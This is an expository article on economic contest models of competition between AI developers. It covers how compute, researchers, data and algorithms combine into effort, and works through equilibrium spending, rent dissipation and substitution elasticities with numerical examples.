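# Compute, talent, data and algorithms as joint inputs in contest models of AI development

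## How contest models link research inputs to the chance of winning

A contest model describes mathematically how rivals spend resources to raise their chance of winning a prize, usually without being able to recover what they spent if they lose. The economist Gordon Tullock developed the best-known version in papers of 1967 and 1980 about rent-seeking, the effort people put into winning favours such as a monopoly licence. Economists have since used the same mathematics to study lawsuits, elections, wars, sport and patent races. In 2026 several papers applied it to artificial intelligence. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models leading AI laboratories that compete for commercial leadership, and *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that advance a dangerous technology while their profits depend on who is ahead.

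According to Corchón's *The theory of contests*, a modeller has to specify the contenders, their possible actions, the prize, the cost of each action, and a contest success function. This function is the formula that turns all contenders' efforts into each one's probability of winning.

### Two developers and one prize

Take two AI developers. Each chooses an amount of research effort, x1 and x2, and one of them wins a prize worth V, say $100 billion of future profit from leading the market. Tullock's contest success function gives Developer 1 the probability

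p1 = x1^r / (x1^r + x2^r)

and Developer 2 the remainder. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, writes the same relation as odds, which is easier to work with: p1/p2 = (x1/x2)^r. Only the ratio of efforts matters. If both developers double their effort, nobody's chances change.

The exponent r, the decisiveness of the contest, is the percentage change in the odds of winning for each one percent change in relative effort. Hirshleifer calls it the mass effect parameter, while Hausken (2016) uses "decisiveness" and "contest intensity". The table shows, at three values of r, the chance of winning with a twofold lead in effort and the lead a developer would need for an 80 percent chance.

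| Decisiveness r | Odds with twice the rival's effort | Chance of winning | Lead needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 to 1 | 59% | 16-fold |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 4-fold |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 2-fold |

At r = 0 the contest is a pure lottery in which effort makes no difference. As r grows without limit, the contest approaches an all-pay auction, where the side with slightly more effort wins for certain. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) explains the range between these extremes by noise. Suppose each rival's performance is its effort multiplied by a random shock. When the shocks vary widely, luck often overturns a lead, and r is low.

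A Tullock contest can describe research if each unit of effort is treated as one draw from a common urn of ideas and the best idea wins. A developer with twice as many draws as a rival is then twice as likely to hold the best idea, which is the case r = 1. Tullock had lobbying in mind, but *A generalized Tullock contest* (Chowdhury and Sheremeta, 2010) cites a 2003 result by Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe that gives conditions under which innovation tournaments and patent races are strategically equivalent to a Tullock contest. That result does not settle whether AI development meets those conditions.

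When r is above 1, a developer that puts in far less effort than its rival faces increasing returns. Hirshleifer's formula for the turning point implies that at r = 2, each further unit of effort adds more to the developer's chance of winning than the last, until its effort reaches about 58 percent of its rival's. After that, the gains shrink. When r is 1 or less, they shrink from the start.

### What the rivals spend

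The theory predicts each developer's spending using a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices in which neither developer could do better by changing only its own. Suppose two developers have equal costs and make the same effort. One percent more effort raises a developer's odds by r percent, which raises its chance of winning by r/4 of a percentage point. At r = 1 and a prize of $100 billion, that increase is worth $250 million. The developer adds effort until one percent more also costs $250 million, which happens when it is spending $25 billion. In general, each developer spends rV/4, where V is the value of the prize.

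Rent dissipation is the rivals' total spending as a share of the prize's value. Here it equals r/2, which is a quarter of the prize at r = 0.5 and half at r = 1. At r = 2, the two developers together spend the whole $100 billion and neither expects any profit. Above r = 2, no equilibrium in fixed amounts exists, because a developer that matched its rival would do better to stay out.

In all these cases, each developer still wins half the time. Both would gain if they both halved their spending, but neither wants to do so alone. The spending may still produce something of value. Corchón places research and development among the contests in which the effort is useful in itself, unlike those that produce nothing of value, such as the fight for a monopoly licence.

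### Why one "effort" is not enough

So far x has been a single number, which is a simplification. Jia and colleagues note that effort can be the output of an ordinary production function with many purchased inputs. A war effort, for instance, combines several kinds of labour and arms. They keep these production functions in the background because their subject is the contest itself.

Most of the practical questions about AI concern how inputs such as chips and talent combine, which a contest model with a single effort variable, x, leaves out. Suppose two developers each spend $25 billion, one mostly on chips and the other mostly on salaries. If x stands for money, their efforts are equal by definition. But the second developer may have excellent staff waiting for chips, and a government that restricts its chip purchases may hurt it badly or hardly at all.

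To account for several inputs, a model can let x be composite effort, a single quantity of research effort that each rival produces from those inputs. The decisiveness parameter r then links composite effort to the odds of winning. The effective decisiveness of an input is the percentage change in the odds from a one percent increase in that input, with the other inputs held fixed. It can be much smaller than r.

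By a rough calculation from Gan's calibration, a laboratory with twice its rival's research compute has odds of only 1.36 to 1 of winning. In Gan's contest, the odds depend on arrival dates. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a year's lead multiplies them by 2.5. A laboratory that cuts the share of its compute going to research from 50 to 25 percent arrives 4.1 months later. A Tullock function with an exponent of about 0.44 would give the same 1.36 to 1 odds. The gain from doubling research compute is small partly because, in Gan's model, quadrupling it only doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability. Gan does not report the exponent, and it is not an empirical estimate, because Gan chose the value of a month's lead to make racing laboratories put an assumed half of their compute into research.

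### The four inputs

Compute is the capacity of chips, together with the data centres and electricity that run them. It is a rival good because a chip that one developer is using is not available to another. Within a company, serving customers, testing ideas and training the next model also compete for the same machines. Experimental compute is the part used to test research ideas, rather than for the final training run or serving users. This part is surprisingly large. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

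Researchers are also a rival input. When a researcher moves to another laboratory, the first laboratory loses their working hours. Laboratories compete for researchers by offering salaries and shares.

Any number of developers can train on the same public data, such as web pages, without using it up. A developer can keep other data to itself, such as records of how customers use its products or worked examples it pays specialists to write.

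Algorithms differ from the other three inputs because they are a stock of knowledge. Cunningham and colleagues measure them by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. By one simple measure, the training compute needed to match OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. A developer has to find improvements itself or learn of those others have found, because it cannot order them from a supplier.

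### From inputs to capability

The four inputs therefore do not stand side by side. Cunningham and colleagues arrange them on two levels, and the structure is simple enough to put in words:

1. Researchers and experimental compute, with growing help from AI systems, produce new algorithms, which add to the existing stock.
2. Algorithms, training compute and data together produce the capability of a model.

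A contest model adds one more step, from relative capability to the odds of winning.

An input's effect on the odds of winning is the product of the percentage responses at each step between them. In a hypothetical example, if 1 percent more researchers raises a developer's algorithmic efficiency by 0.5 percent, and 1 percent more algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 0.6 percent, then 1 percent more researchers raises capability by 0.3 percent. If the decisiveness parameter r is 2, the odds improve by 0.6 percent, so the effective decisiveness of researchers is 0.6. Compute raises capability through both experiments and the final training run, and the two effects add up. A developer with a fixed stock of chips has to trade one use off against the other.

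The two levels also work at different speeds. More training compute improves the next AI model, while a larger research staff gradually improves the stock of algorithms, and those gains carry over to every later model. A simpler contest model can combine both levels into one production function whose output is composite effort, which makes the algebra much easier but omits this difference in timing.

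How much an input is worth depends on how easily other inputs can replace it. The standard measure of this is the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose a restaurant can wash its dishes by machine or by hand. If wages rise by 10 percent while the price of machines stays the same, and the restaurant raises its ratio of machines to dishwashers by 15 percent, σ is about 1.5 and the two inputs are substitutes. If the ratio did not change at all, σ would be zero. The restaurant would need machines and people in fixed proportions, so an extra machine would be useless without someone to load it. The value of σ between researchers and experimental compute matters a great deal for AI, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the attempt to estimate it as inconclusive.

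### Limits of the race picture

Real AI development has more than two contenders, and the effect of adding rivals depends on what a model treats as the downside of speed. The Tullock function extends to more rivals by dividing each one's x^r by the sum over all of them. At r = 1 and a prize of $100 billion, equal rivals spend $25 billion each when there are two and $18.75 billion each when there are four, so total spending rises from $50 billion to $75 billion. In Gan's calibration, laboratories put 11 percent of their compute into research when there are two of them, 50 percent when there are three, and 95 percent, the upper limit, when there are four. They are held back mainly by a shared risk of catastrophe rather than by the expense, and each laboratory counts a smaller fraction of that danger as more join. When Gan instead fixes the danger that each laboratory creates, research shares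 can fall as the number of laboratories grows.

The extension also assumes that if a third developer drops out, the relative odds of the other two stay the same. Corchón considers this assumption debatable. It fails if the third developer was selling mostly to one rival's customers.

A contest may also have several prizes. For example, a developer can lead in coding tools and trail in consumer apps. Colonel Blotto games, in which rivals divide limited resources among several battlefields, fit this situation better than a single-prize contest does. The modeller still has to choose a rule for how resources determine the outcome on each battlefield. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) compares the classic winner-take-all rule with the Tullock function and recommends the Tullock function for market competition, where partial rewards are realistic. Hirshleifer had already pointed out that p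 can represent a share of the prize as well as the chance of winning all of it.

Definitions of winning also differ. Gan defines it as commercial leadership, which a laboratory can miss even if it arrives first, because customers can switch. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the United States and China as the players. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) gives a country that races and wins a 0.85 probability of avoiding catastrophe. At that probability, the expected value of winning is zero if loss of control is about 5.7 times as bad as a safe win is good, and negative if it is worse than that. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that firms in a market with enough competitors race even though reaching their goal has negative expected value for them.

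That raises doubt about whether "race" is the right word. The essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* disputes the familiar argument that we must build the technology because otherwise our rivals will. Fudenberg and Koh formalize this doubt. When the risk of disaster is low relative to the profit from further progress, each firm in their model continues regardless of what the other does. When the risk is high, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival also stops, so the firms face a coordination problem. How strongly profits depend on relative position still affects how far the firms go before stopping. In one example, where the firms see each other's decisions immediately, raising that sensitivity from zero to one moves the latest possible stopping point from about 1.0 to 3.5 units of time.

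## When effort is a product of several inputs

*Multi-activity contests* (Arbatskaya and Mialon, 2010) models a contest in which two players can each spend on several activities. Its examples are firms that seek government favours by becoming more efficient and by lobbying, employees who work hard and court their managers, and athletes who train and take drugs. The paper does not discuss AI, so treating compute, talent and data as three such activities is an application of the theory, and it works only as far as the theory's assumptions fit AI research.

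Suppose that two AI developers value a prize equally, at V. Each buys its inputs at constant prices, which may differ between the two. Write q1k for the quantity of input k that Developer 1 buys and c1k for the price it pays, and q2k and c2k for Developer 2. In Arbatskaya and Mialon's contest success function, the odds depend on the ratio of the two developers' quantities of each input. With three inputs:

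p1/p2 = (q11/q21)^α1 × (q12/q22)^α2 × (q13/q23)^α3

This is the Cobb-Douglas form, which raises each input to a fixed exponent and multiplies the results. The exponent αk is the effective decisiveness of input k, and in this model it does not depend on how much of any input a developer has. With only one input, the formula becomes Tullock's function and the exponent is r.

### The assumptions behind the formula

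Arbatskaya and Mialon derive this formula from a list of axioms. The first three are about contests in general. The first is that a developer that uses some of every input has a positive chance of winning, and one that uses nothing has none. The second, which Corchón considers debatable, is that a third contender's efforts do not affect the relative odds of the other two. The third is that a contest with an inactive third contender is the same as a contest between two. Together, these imply that each developer has a score that depends only on its own inputs, and that its chance of winning is its score divided by the sum of the scores. The fourth axiom is that more of any input raises the chance of winning. These four axioms still allow the score to be almost any increasing function of the inputs.

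The fifth axiom, which is the most important, is that the odds stay the same if both developers multiply their use of one input by the same factor and keep their other inputs fixed. For example, a developer with three times its rival's chips gains no further advantage over that rival when both double their chips.

This forces the Cobb-Douglas form. If both developers double their compute, their scores must rise by the same factor, or the odds would change. That factor cannot depend on how many chips or researchers Developer 1 has, because it must match Developer 2's factor whatever Developer 2 has. It therefore depends only on the proportional increase in compute. Among increasing functions, only power functions have this property, so doubling compute multiplies the score by 2^α from any starting point. The same argument applies to every other input. Each input has the same exponent for both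 developers because their scores rise by the same factor.

The result uses two further axioms. The first is that neither developer wins if each lacks at least one input. The second is that only inputs affect the chances of winning, so developers with equal inputs have equal chances. Without the second axiom, one developer's score could include a constant multiplier, for example because that developer has better algorithms.

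The fifth axiom requires the odds to stay the same when both sides actually double their chips, as well as when the units of measurement change. Arbatskaya and Mialon point out that, under the axiom, it makes no difference whether one measures an activity in hours or in minutes. This is a weaker defence than it seems, because any model gives the same predictions in new units if the modeller converts its constants too. Suppose two laboratories have 100 units of compute each, and every unit needs one researcher to make use of it. The first has 200 researchers and the second has 100. Both produce 100 units of effort, so their odds are even. If both double their compute, the first produces 200 units and the second still produces 100, so at r = 1 the odds become 2 to 1, which the axiom rules out. In their conclusion, Arbatskaya and Mialon suggest relaxing it.

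### A weaker scaling rule

Rai and Sarin (2007), in *Generalized Contest Success Functions*, had already used a milder rule, under which the odds stay the same if every contestant multiplies all its inputs by the same factor. For example, the odds don't change if everyone doubles chips, staff and data together, but they may change if everyone doubles only chips.

This rule allows any homogeneous production function, meaning one in which doubling all the inputs multiplies the output by a fixed factor, as long as the factor is the same for every contestant. A weighted sum of the inputs qualifies. Rai and Sarin also require more of any input to help at least slightly, which rules out exact fixed proportions but allows functions arbitrarily close to them.

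Even within the Cobb-Douglas family, contestants can have different exponents if each contestant's exponents add up to the same total. Suppose one laboratory's exponents are 0.7 for compute and 0.3 for talent, and another's are 0.5 and 0.5. If both double their compute, the first laboratory's odds improve by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 15 percent. A general abundance of chips would then favour the laboratory whose methods rely on them more, which cannot happen in Arbatskaya and Mialon's model.

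Some inputs cannot be bought during the contest. Rai and Sarin treat an athlete's natural ability as an input with a fixed quantity, and a modeller could treat a developer's existing stock of algorithms the same way. The stock's effect depends on the production function. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the stock multiplies the effect of the inputs the developer buys, so it doesn't help a developer that buys nothing. In a weighted sum, the stock is a head start that gives the developer some chance of winning without spending anything.

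Rai and Sarin also distinguish mediated contests, where an administrator decides how investments count, from unmediated ones such as wars and elections, where each side has its own technology. The assumption that equal inputs bring equal chances of winning suits mediated contests better, such as a competition for research grants. It is a simplification for AI developers, who have their own research methods and no administrator to score their spending.

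### Solving the model

Let r be the sum of the exponents αk, a sum that Arbatskaya and Mialon write as α. Let composite effort x be the product of the inputs, each raised to the power αk/r. These new exponents add up to one, so doubling every input doubles x. The odds are then p1/p2 = (x1/x2)^r, which is the ordinary Tullock function, so the contest's decisiveness is r, the sum of the original exponents.

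The solution has three steps:

1. **Minimise cost.** One percent more of input k raises composite effort by αk/r percent, and it costs 1 percent of what the developer already spends on that input. The mix is cheapest when an extra dollar adds the same effort whichever input it buys. This happens when spending on each input is proportional to its exponent.
2. **Reduce the problem to one effort.** Each developer now has a unit cost index, the lowest cost at which it can produce one unit of composite effort. The index is a weighted geometric average of the prices it pays, times a constant that is the same for both developers. All that remains is to choose how much composite effort to produce.
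3. **Solve the one-effort contest.** One percent more effort now raises a developer's chance of winning by r × p1 × p2 percentage points, which is r/4 when the two are equal. By the same balance of gain and cost as between equal developers, each one spends r × p1 × p2 × V.

The expression in the third step is the same for both developers, so they spend the same amount even when one is the favourite and gets more effort from that spending.

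Arbatskaya and Mialon condense all the price differences into one number, the overall relative strength of the second player:

Θ = (c11/c21)^α1 × (c12/c22)^α2 × (c13/c23)^α3

When Θ is below 1, Developer 1 has the lower unit cost and is the favourite. In equilibrium, it wins with probability 1/(1+Θ), each developer spends αk × V × Θ/(1+Θ)² on input k, and rent dissipation is 2rΘ/(1+Θ)². If the developers are equally strong, Θ is 1 and dissipation is r/2, as in a contest with a single input. For a given r, any imbalance between them reduces total spending.

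Only the ratio of one developer's prices to the other's matters. If the price of chips doubles for both, each buys half as many, spends the same amount as before and has the same chance of winning.

### An example with three inputs

Suppose the prize is worth 100, and the exponents are 0.6 for compute, 0.4 for talent and 0.2 for data, which add up to 1.2. Developer 2 pays twice as much as Developer 1 for compute, Developer 1 pays 1.5 times as much as Developer 2 for talent, and both pay the same for data. These numbers are illustrative.

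Compute contributes a factor of 0.5^0.6, or about 0.66, to Developer 2's relative strength. Talent contributes 1.5^0.4, or about 1.18, and data contributes 1. Multiplying these gives Θ ≈ 0.776. Developer 1 therefore wins with a probability of 1/1.776, or about 56 percent. If Developer 2 had no advantage in talent, Developer 1's chance would be about 60 percent.

The table sets the lower price of each input at 1 and shows what the developers buy.

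| Input | Spending by each developer | Quantity, Developer 1 | Quantity, Developer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 14.8 | 14.8 | 7.4 |
| Talent | 9.8 | 6.6 | 9.8 |
| Data | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Total | 29.5 | | |

Both developers spend the same amount on each input, but Developer 1 gets twice as much compute and Developer 2 gets 50 percent more researchers. Each spends 29.5 in total, and Developer 1 produces about 24 percent more composite effort. Together they spend about 59 percent of the prize, compared with 60 percent if they faced equal prices. These fairly large price differences therefore hardly affect total spending, but they do affect profits. Developer 1 has an expected net gain of 26.8 and Developer 2 has one of 14.2, whereas each would expect 20 at equal prices.

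The two developers' totals are equal only if the prize is worth the same to both. A small extension of the third step shows that each developer's spending is proportional to its own valuation. If the prize were worth 150 to Developer 1 and still 100 to Developer 2, they would spend about 39 and 26, and Developer 1's odds would rise from 1.3:1 to about 2.1:1. So a gap between two real laboratories' budgets does not by itself contradict the model.

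Budget shares are a sharper test. In the example, both developers put half their money into compute, a third into talent and a sixth into data, despite facing different prices. If real developers that face very different chip prices spend very different shares of their budgets on chips, either their exponents differ or the Cobb-Douglas form is wrong.

### When the equilibrium exists

The third step finds an amount at which neither developer wants to spend slightly more or less. But the weaker developer can also spend nothing. It stays in only if its chance of winning is worth at least what it spends, which requires the favourite's chance of winning to be at most 1/r.

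Arbatskaya and Mialon's condition for a pure-strategy equilibrium, in which the players choose fixed amounts, depends on r and the players' relative strength, Θ. When r is 1 or less, the contest always has exactly one such equilibrium. When r is above 1 and no more than 2, it has one if Θ lies between r − 1 and 1/(r − 1). In the example, r = 1.2, so the range is 0.2 to 5, and Developer 2 would have to pay about 19 times as much as Developer 1 for compute before the equilibrium disappeared. At r = 1.5 the range is only 0.5 to 2, and at r = 2 the developers must be equally strong.

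Outside the range, economists have to look for equilibria in which players randomise their spending. Arbatskaya and Mialon leave those cases aside, which they acknowledge limits their analysis to contests with fairly few activities. They also use the model to study what happens when the rules restrict one activity. In a later paper, *Dynamic Multi‐Activity Contests* (2012), they let players commit to long-run activities before choosing short-run ones.

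### Inputs a developer can do without

Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, a developer that uses none of an input is certain to lose to a rival that uses some of every input. Hausken (2016), in *Additive Multi-Effort Contests*, objects that this becomes less realistic as the number of inputs grows. For example, a presidential campaign can succeed without attack advertisements or volunteers knocking on doors. The journal version, Hausken's *Additive multi-effort contests* (2020), softens the objection by allowing that some contests, such as those for promotion, may require every kind of effort.

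*Additive multi-effort contests with multiple investment opportunities* (Hausken, 2020) instead adds the inputs, giving each its own weight and exponent. The paper shows that in the simplest case, where every exponent equals 1, each player uses only the input with the lowest cost per unit of impact. This does not fit AI developers, who pay for chips and researchers at the same time. If the inputs have diminishing returns, however, a player will generally use several of them.

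Adding a second input can lower total spending if the inputs are added together and raise it if they are multiplied. Suppose two equal players compete for a prize of 10 and each input has a price of 1. With one input and an exponent of 1, each player spends 2.5, for a total of 5. Now add a second input with an exponent of 0.5. By Hausken's formula for additive efforts, each player spends 2 on the first input and 0.25 on the second, so total spending falls to 4.5. The players produce the same effort as before but get part of it more cheaply. In the Cobb-Douglas version, the sum of the exponents, r, rises from 1 to 1.5, so each player spends 3.75 and total spending rises to 7.5.

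The two forms also differ in how a player reacts to a price rise. In the additive example, a player uses less of its first input as the price rises, and stops using it when the price reaches 2.09 times what the other player pays. A Cobb-Douglas player keeps spending the same share of its budget on the input, so it buys less but never stops using it.

Hausken (2021), in *Axiomatizing Additive Multi-Effort Contests*, attributes the need for every input to the axiom about rescaling one input at a time, and replaces that axiom. Under one of the new axioms, moving effort from one activity to an equivalent one leaves the chances of winning unchanged. This makes the inputs too interchangeable for AI research, since it would mean that a laboratory could replace its whole research staff with chips of equal impact and compete just as well.

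The objection about zero inputs hardly matters for compute or researchers, because every serious developer has some of both. It matters more for inputs that a developer might skip altogether, such as licensed books or worked examples from paid specialists. When an input is small but not zero, the formula lowers the odds surprisingly little. With an exponent of 0.2 for data, a developer with a tenth of its rival's data has odds 37 percent lower than it would have with equal data, and it could make up for this with 2.2 times as much compute. With a thousandth of the data, it would still have a quarter of the odds it would have with equal data. This is a bigger problem than the treatment of zero for anyone who thinks that some minimum amount of data is indispensable.

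### Counting inputs

Because r is the sum of the exponents, a contest with more inputs is more decisive and more wasteful, but only if the existing exponents do not change when an input is added. Under that condition, Arbatskaya and Mialon show that if players are equal and every activity has the same exponent, rent dissipation rises in proportion to the number of activities. With exponents of 0.4, five activities would use up the whole prize.

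Suppose a modeller splits compute into two inputs, chips at a site in Texas and chips at a site in Virginia, and gives each the old exponent of 0.6. Then r rises from 1.2 to 1.8. At equal prices, predicted dissipation rises from 60 to 90 percent of the prize, although only the labels have changed. With the unequal prices of the earlier example, Θ falls to about 0.51, outside the permitted range of 0.8 to 1.25, so there is no longer a pure-strategy equilibrium.

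If the modeller instead splits the exponent, giving each site 0.3, the predictions about spending and winning don't change. This is still not quite right, because the formula multiplies the two sites' chip counts and so gives no chance to a developer with all its chips in Texas. Chips at the two sites do the same job, so the modeller should add them together before applying any exponent.

Additive models have a similar problem. If an input has an exponent of 0.5, splitting it into two equal parts and adding their separate contributions makes it appear 41 percent more productive. Hausken guards against this by keeping only the cheapest of any efforts that have the same exponent and the same impact.

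Whether a new input raises r therefore depends on what the input is. Lobbying gives a firm a way to win government favours that is separate from efficiency, so the exponent on efficiency may well stay the same when lobbying begins. Data, by contrast, is part of the research process that already produces composite effort. If doubling all the research inputs doubles composite effort, their exponents must add up to the decisiveness of the contest, however finely the modeller divides the inputs. If the earlier example left out data, on the assumption that it grows in step with the other inputs, the exponents would have to be 0.72 for compute and 0.48 for talent, which still add up to 1.2.

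The number of inputs therefore does not determine r. Contest results also cannot be used to tell how much of r comes from returns to scale in producing effort and how much from the decisiveness of the contest. If doubling all inputs more than doubled composite effort, the odds would respond to total spending just as they would in a more decisive contest.

### When different production functions give the same contest

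*When is a contest "additive"?* (Giebe and Gürtler, 2026) gives exact conditions under which the choice between adding and multiplying is only a matter of convenience. It studies tournaments of the kind that the economists Lazear and Rosen introduced in 1981, in which each player's output depends on effort and a random component, and the highest output wins the top prize. Giebe and Gürtler call the random component skill, though players do not know their own and it could equally be luck. *A General Framework for Studying Contests* (Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler, 2019) treats both this kind of tournament and Tullock's contest as special cases of a single model.

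Most work on these tournaments assumes that output is effort plus skill. If output is effort times skill instead, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log effort plus log skill, without changing who comes first. If the modeller also writes costs as a function of log effort and uses the distribution of log skill, the multiplicative tournament is strategically equivalent to an additive one, meaning that the two differ only in how the players' choices are labelled.

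Giebe and Gürtler prove that a tournament is equivalent to the additive one if and only if the rate at which skill can replace effort is the product of two terms, one that depends only on effort and one that depends only on skill. Many standard functions meet this condition, including the Cobb-Douglas function and the wider CES family, in which the ease of replacing one input with another stays constant. The function effort + skill + (effort × skill²) does not meet it.

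The equivalence between adding skill to effort and multiplying the two does not extend to prize design when the distribution of skill stays the same. If skill follows an exponential distribution and output is effort plus skill, every division of the prize money motivates players equally well, provided the last-placed player gets nothing. If output is instead effort times skill, it is best to give everything to the winner, because extra effort is then most useful for overtaking highly skilled opponents, who are the ones that matter when only first place wins a prize.

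These results are about how effort combines with skill, so they do not show that the way compute combines with researchers is irrelevant. Giebe and Gürtler's condition is stricter for players who make several kinds of effort. The rate at which any one variable can replace another must pass the same test and must not depend on any third variable.

In AI, whether that condition holds depends on the production function. Suppose luck multiplies composite effort, as it does in the noise-based account of Tullock's function. The condition then holds if composite effort is a Cobb-Douglas function of compute and researchers, because taking logarithms turns the whole product into a sum. It fails for any other CES function. For example, if researchers are hard to replace, more compute adds little when they are scarce, so a small amount of luck makes up for losing it. When researchers are plentiful,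 the same compute adds more, and it takes much more luck to make up for losing it. The condition also fails for Hausken's sums of inputs, because one input's contribution relative to the total depends on how much the others have added.

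## Substitutes, complements and bottleneck inputs

Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, 1 percent more compute improves a developer's odds by the same percentage no matter how many chips each of its researchers already has. This is implausible for a laboratory whose extra chips would sit idle. A CES function drops this assumption by letting the elasticity of substitution, σ, take any value from zero upwards.

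With two inputs, compute C and talent T, composite effort is

F = (a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × T^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The weight a lies between 0 and 1. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, but it approaches the Cobb-Douglas function C^a × T^(1−a) as σ nears 1. Doubling both inputs doubles F, so the function satisfies the scaling rule of Rai and Sarin, and the odds of winning are (F1/F2)^r. The single-developer results below are derived for the AI case by combining that rule with textbook production theory, and are not taken from a paper.

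### The effective decisiveness of one input

The effective decisiveness of compute is r times its output elasticity, s, which is the percentage by which 1 percent more compute raises composite effort. For the CES function,

s = a × C^ρ / (a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × T^ρ)

This is compute's share of the sum inside the brackets. Talent has the remaining share, so the two inputs' effective decisiveness always adds up to r.

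As compute grows relative to talent, s moves in a direction that depends on σ:

- If the inputs are complements (σ below 1), ρ is negative and s falls towards zero. Extra compute eventually does almost nothing.
- In the Cobb-Douglas case (σ = 1), s stays at a.
- If the inputs are substitutes (σ above 1), ρ is positive and s rises towards one. Compute eventually does nearly all the work, and talent hardly matters.

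Suppose two developers have equally good research staffs, and Developer 1 has four times as much compute. Let r = 1, give the inputs equal weights, and choose units so that Developer 2 has one unit of each. Developer 2's composite effort is then 1 at every value of σ. At σ = 0.25, for example, ρ is −3. The average of 4^−3 and 1 is about 0.508, and raising that to the power −1/3 gives Developer 1 a composite effort of about 1.25. Its chance of winning is therefore 1.25/2.25, or about 56 percent.

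| σ | Composite effort, Developer 1 | Chance of winning | Effective decisiveness of its compute | Chance with unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 2.50 | 71% | 0.80 | 100% |
| 2.5 | 2.30 | 70% | 0.70 | 100% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 67% | 0.50 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 62% | 0.20 | 67% |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 56% | 0.02 | 56% |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.00 | 50% | 0 | 50% |

Developer 1's chance of winning differs by only four or five percentage points between perfect substitutes and the Cobb-Douglas case (σ = 1), but the gap widens with larger leads. With a hundredfold lead in compute, Developer 1 wins 98 percent of the time if the inputs are perfect substitutes and 91 percent of the time in the Cobb-Douglas case.

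When σ is below 1, additional compute can raise composite effort only up to a limit. With equal weights, that limit is a factor of 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 2 at σ = 0.5 and 1.26 at σ = 0.25. A fourfold compute lead already brings Developer 1 close to these limits. The limit rises quickly as σ approaches 1. At σ = 0.8 it is a factor of 16, which corresponds to a 94 percent chance of winning, so a developer with more chips can still gain a large advantage when inputs are only mildly complementary.

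If Developer 1 has a quarter of its rival's compute instead of four times as much, its chance of winning is 38 percent with perfect substitutes, 33 percent at σ = 1 and 24 percent at σ = 0.25. At σ = 0.25, a fourfold shortage lowers an even chance of winning by 26 points, compared with the 6 points that a fourfold surplus adds.

The choice of units matters more here than for the Cobb-Douglas function. The weights describe how much each input matters at a particular mix, in this case Developer 2's. Someone who starts from a different mix and again sets the weights equal will get different numbers. Saying that "compute and talent have equal weight" therefore means little without stating the mix at which this holds.

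A weak response to compute can also mean either that luck largely decides the contest or that another input is the bottleneck. In a contest with r = 2 and σ = 0.25, a fourfold lead in compute gives Developer 1 a 61 percent chance of winning, about the same as in a Cobb-Douglas contest with r = 0.65. But in the contest with r = 2, 1 percent more talent would improve Developer 1's odds by almost 2 percent. An observer who looked only at compute might therefore overestimate the role of luck.

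### When everything is for sale

The table holds talent equal. If each developer can instead buy both inputs at constant prices, doubling its budget lets it buy twice as much of each, which doubles its composite effort at any σ. One percent more money therefore improves the odds by r percent, so the decisiveness of money is r whether the inputs are substitutes or complements.

The solution from the Cobb-Douglas model therefore still holds, and each developer spends r × p1 × p2 × V. The elasticity of substitution, σ, enters only through the unit cost index. If both developers pay the same prices, their indices are equal and σ has no effect on the contest.

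σ still determines how the developer divides its budget. At the cheapest mix, compute's share of spending equals its output elasticity s. If a laboratory that can buy freely spends 60 percent of its research budget on compute, the effective decisiveness of its compute is 0.6r. This equality fails when an input is rationed. A laboratory that cannot hire all the people it wants at the going salary spends a smaller share of its budget on them than their output elasticity.

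### When one input is fixed

If instead neither developer can change its research staff during the contest, further money can only buy compute. The decisiveness of further spending is then r × s, which depends strongly on σ.

When the inputs are substitutes, the fixed staff gives a developer some chance of winning even without compute. At σ = 2.5, a developer with no compute would have a 24 percent chance against a rival with one unit of each input. When the inputs are complements, the fixed staff limits how much a developer can improve its chance of winning by adding compute.

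This changes how much the developers spend. Assume they have identical staffs, r = 1 and equal weights, and that one unit of compute costs $10 billion and is the amount at which compute and staff have the same output elasticity. Balancing gain against cost as before, each developer spends s × V/4 on compute. Because s depends on how much compute they buy, the equation must be solved separately for each σ. With fixed proportions, s is not defined at the balanced mix, but each developer buys just enough compute for its staff.

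| σ | Compute spending per developer, prize of $160 billion | Compute spending per developer, prize of $800 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | $30 billion | $190 billion |
| 2.5 | $25 billion | $169 billion |
| 1 | $20 billion | $100 billion |
| 0.5 | $16 billion | $40 billion |
| 0.25 | $13 billion | $21 billion |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | $10 billion | $10 billion |

When the prize grows fivefold, spending on compute grows fivefold in the Cobb-Douglas case. It grows more than sixfold with perfect substitutes, because compute becomes more decisive as the developers buy more of it. At σ = 0.25 it grows by only about 60 percent. If developers could also choose how many staff to hire, each would spend $40 billion on the two inputs for the smaller prize and $200 billion for the larger one, whatever the value of σ.

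A complement in fixed supply can give a contest an equilibrium in fixed spending amounts when it would otherwise have none. At r = 3, two equal developers have no such equilibrium if they can buy every input. If their staffs are fixed, σ = 0.5 and the prize is $160 billion, there is an equilibrium in which each spends $30 billion on compute. The effective decisiveness of compute at that point is only 0.75.

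How well either case fits AI depends partly on the time span. A laboratory can't double its experienced staff in a month, but it may be able to in three years. It also depends on whose choice the model describes. One laboratory can hire researchers away from others at the market salary, but all the laboratories together can hire only the researchers who exist, so if they all try to hire more, they mostly raise salaries.

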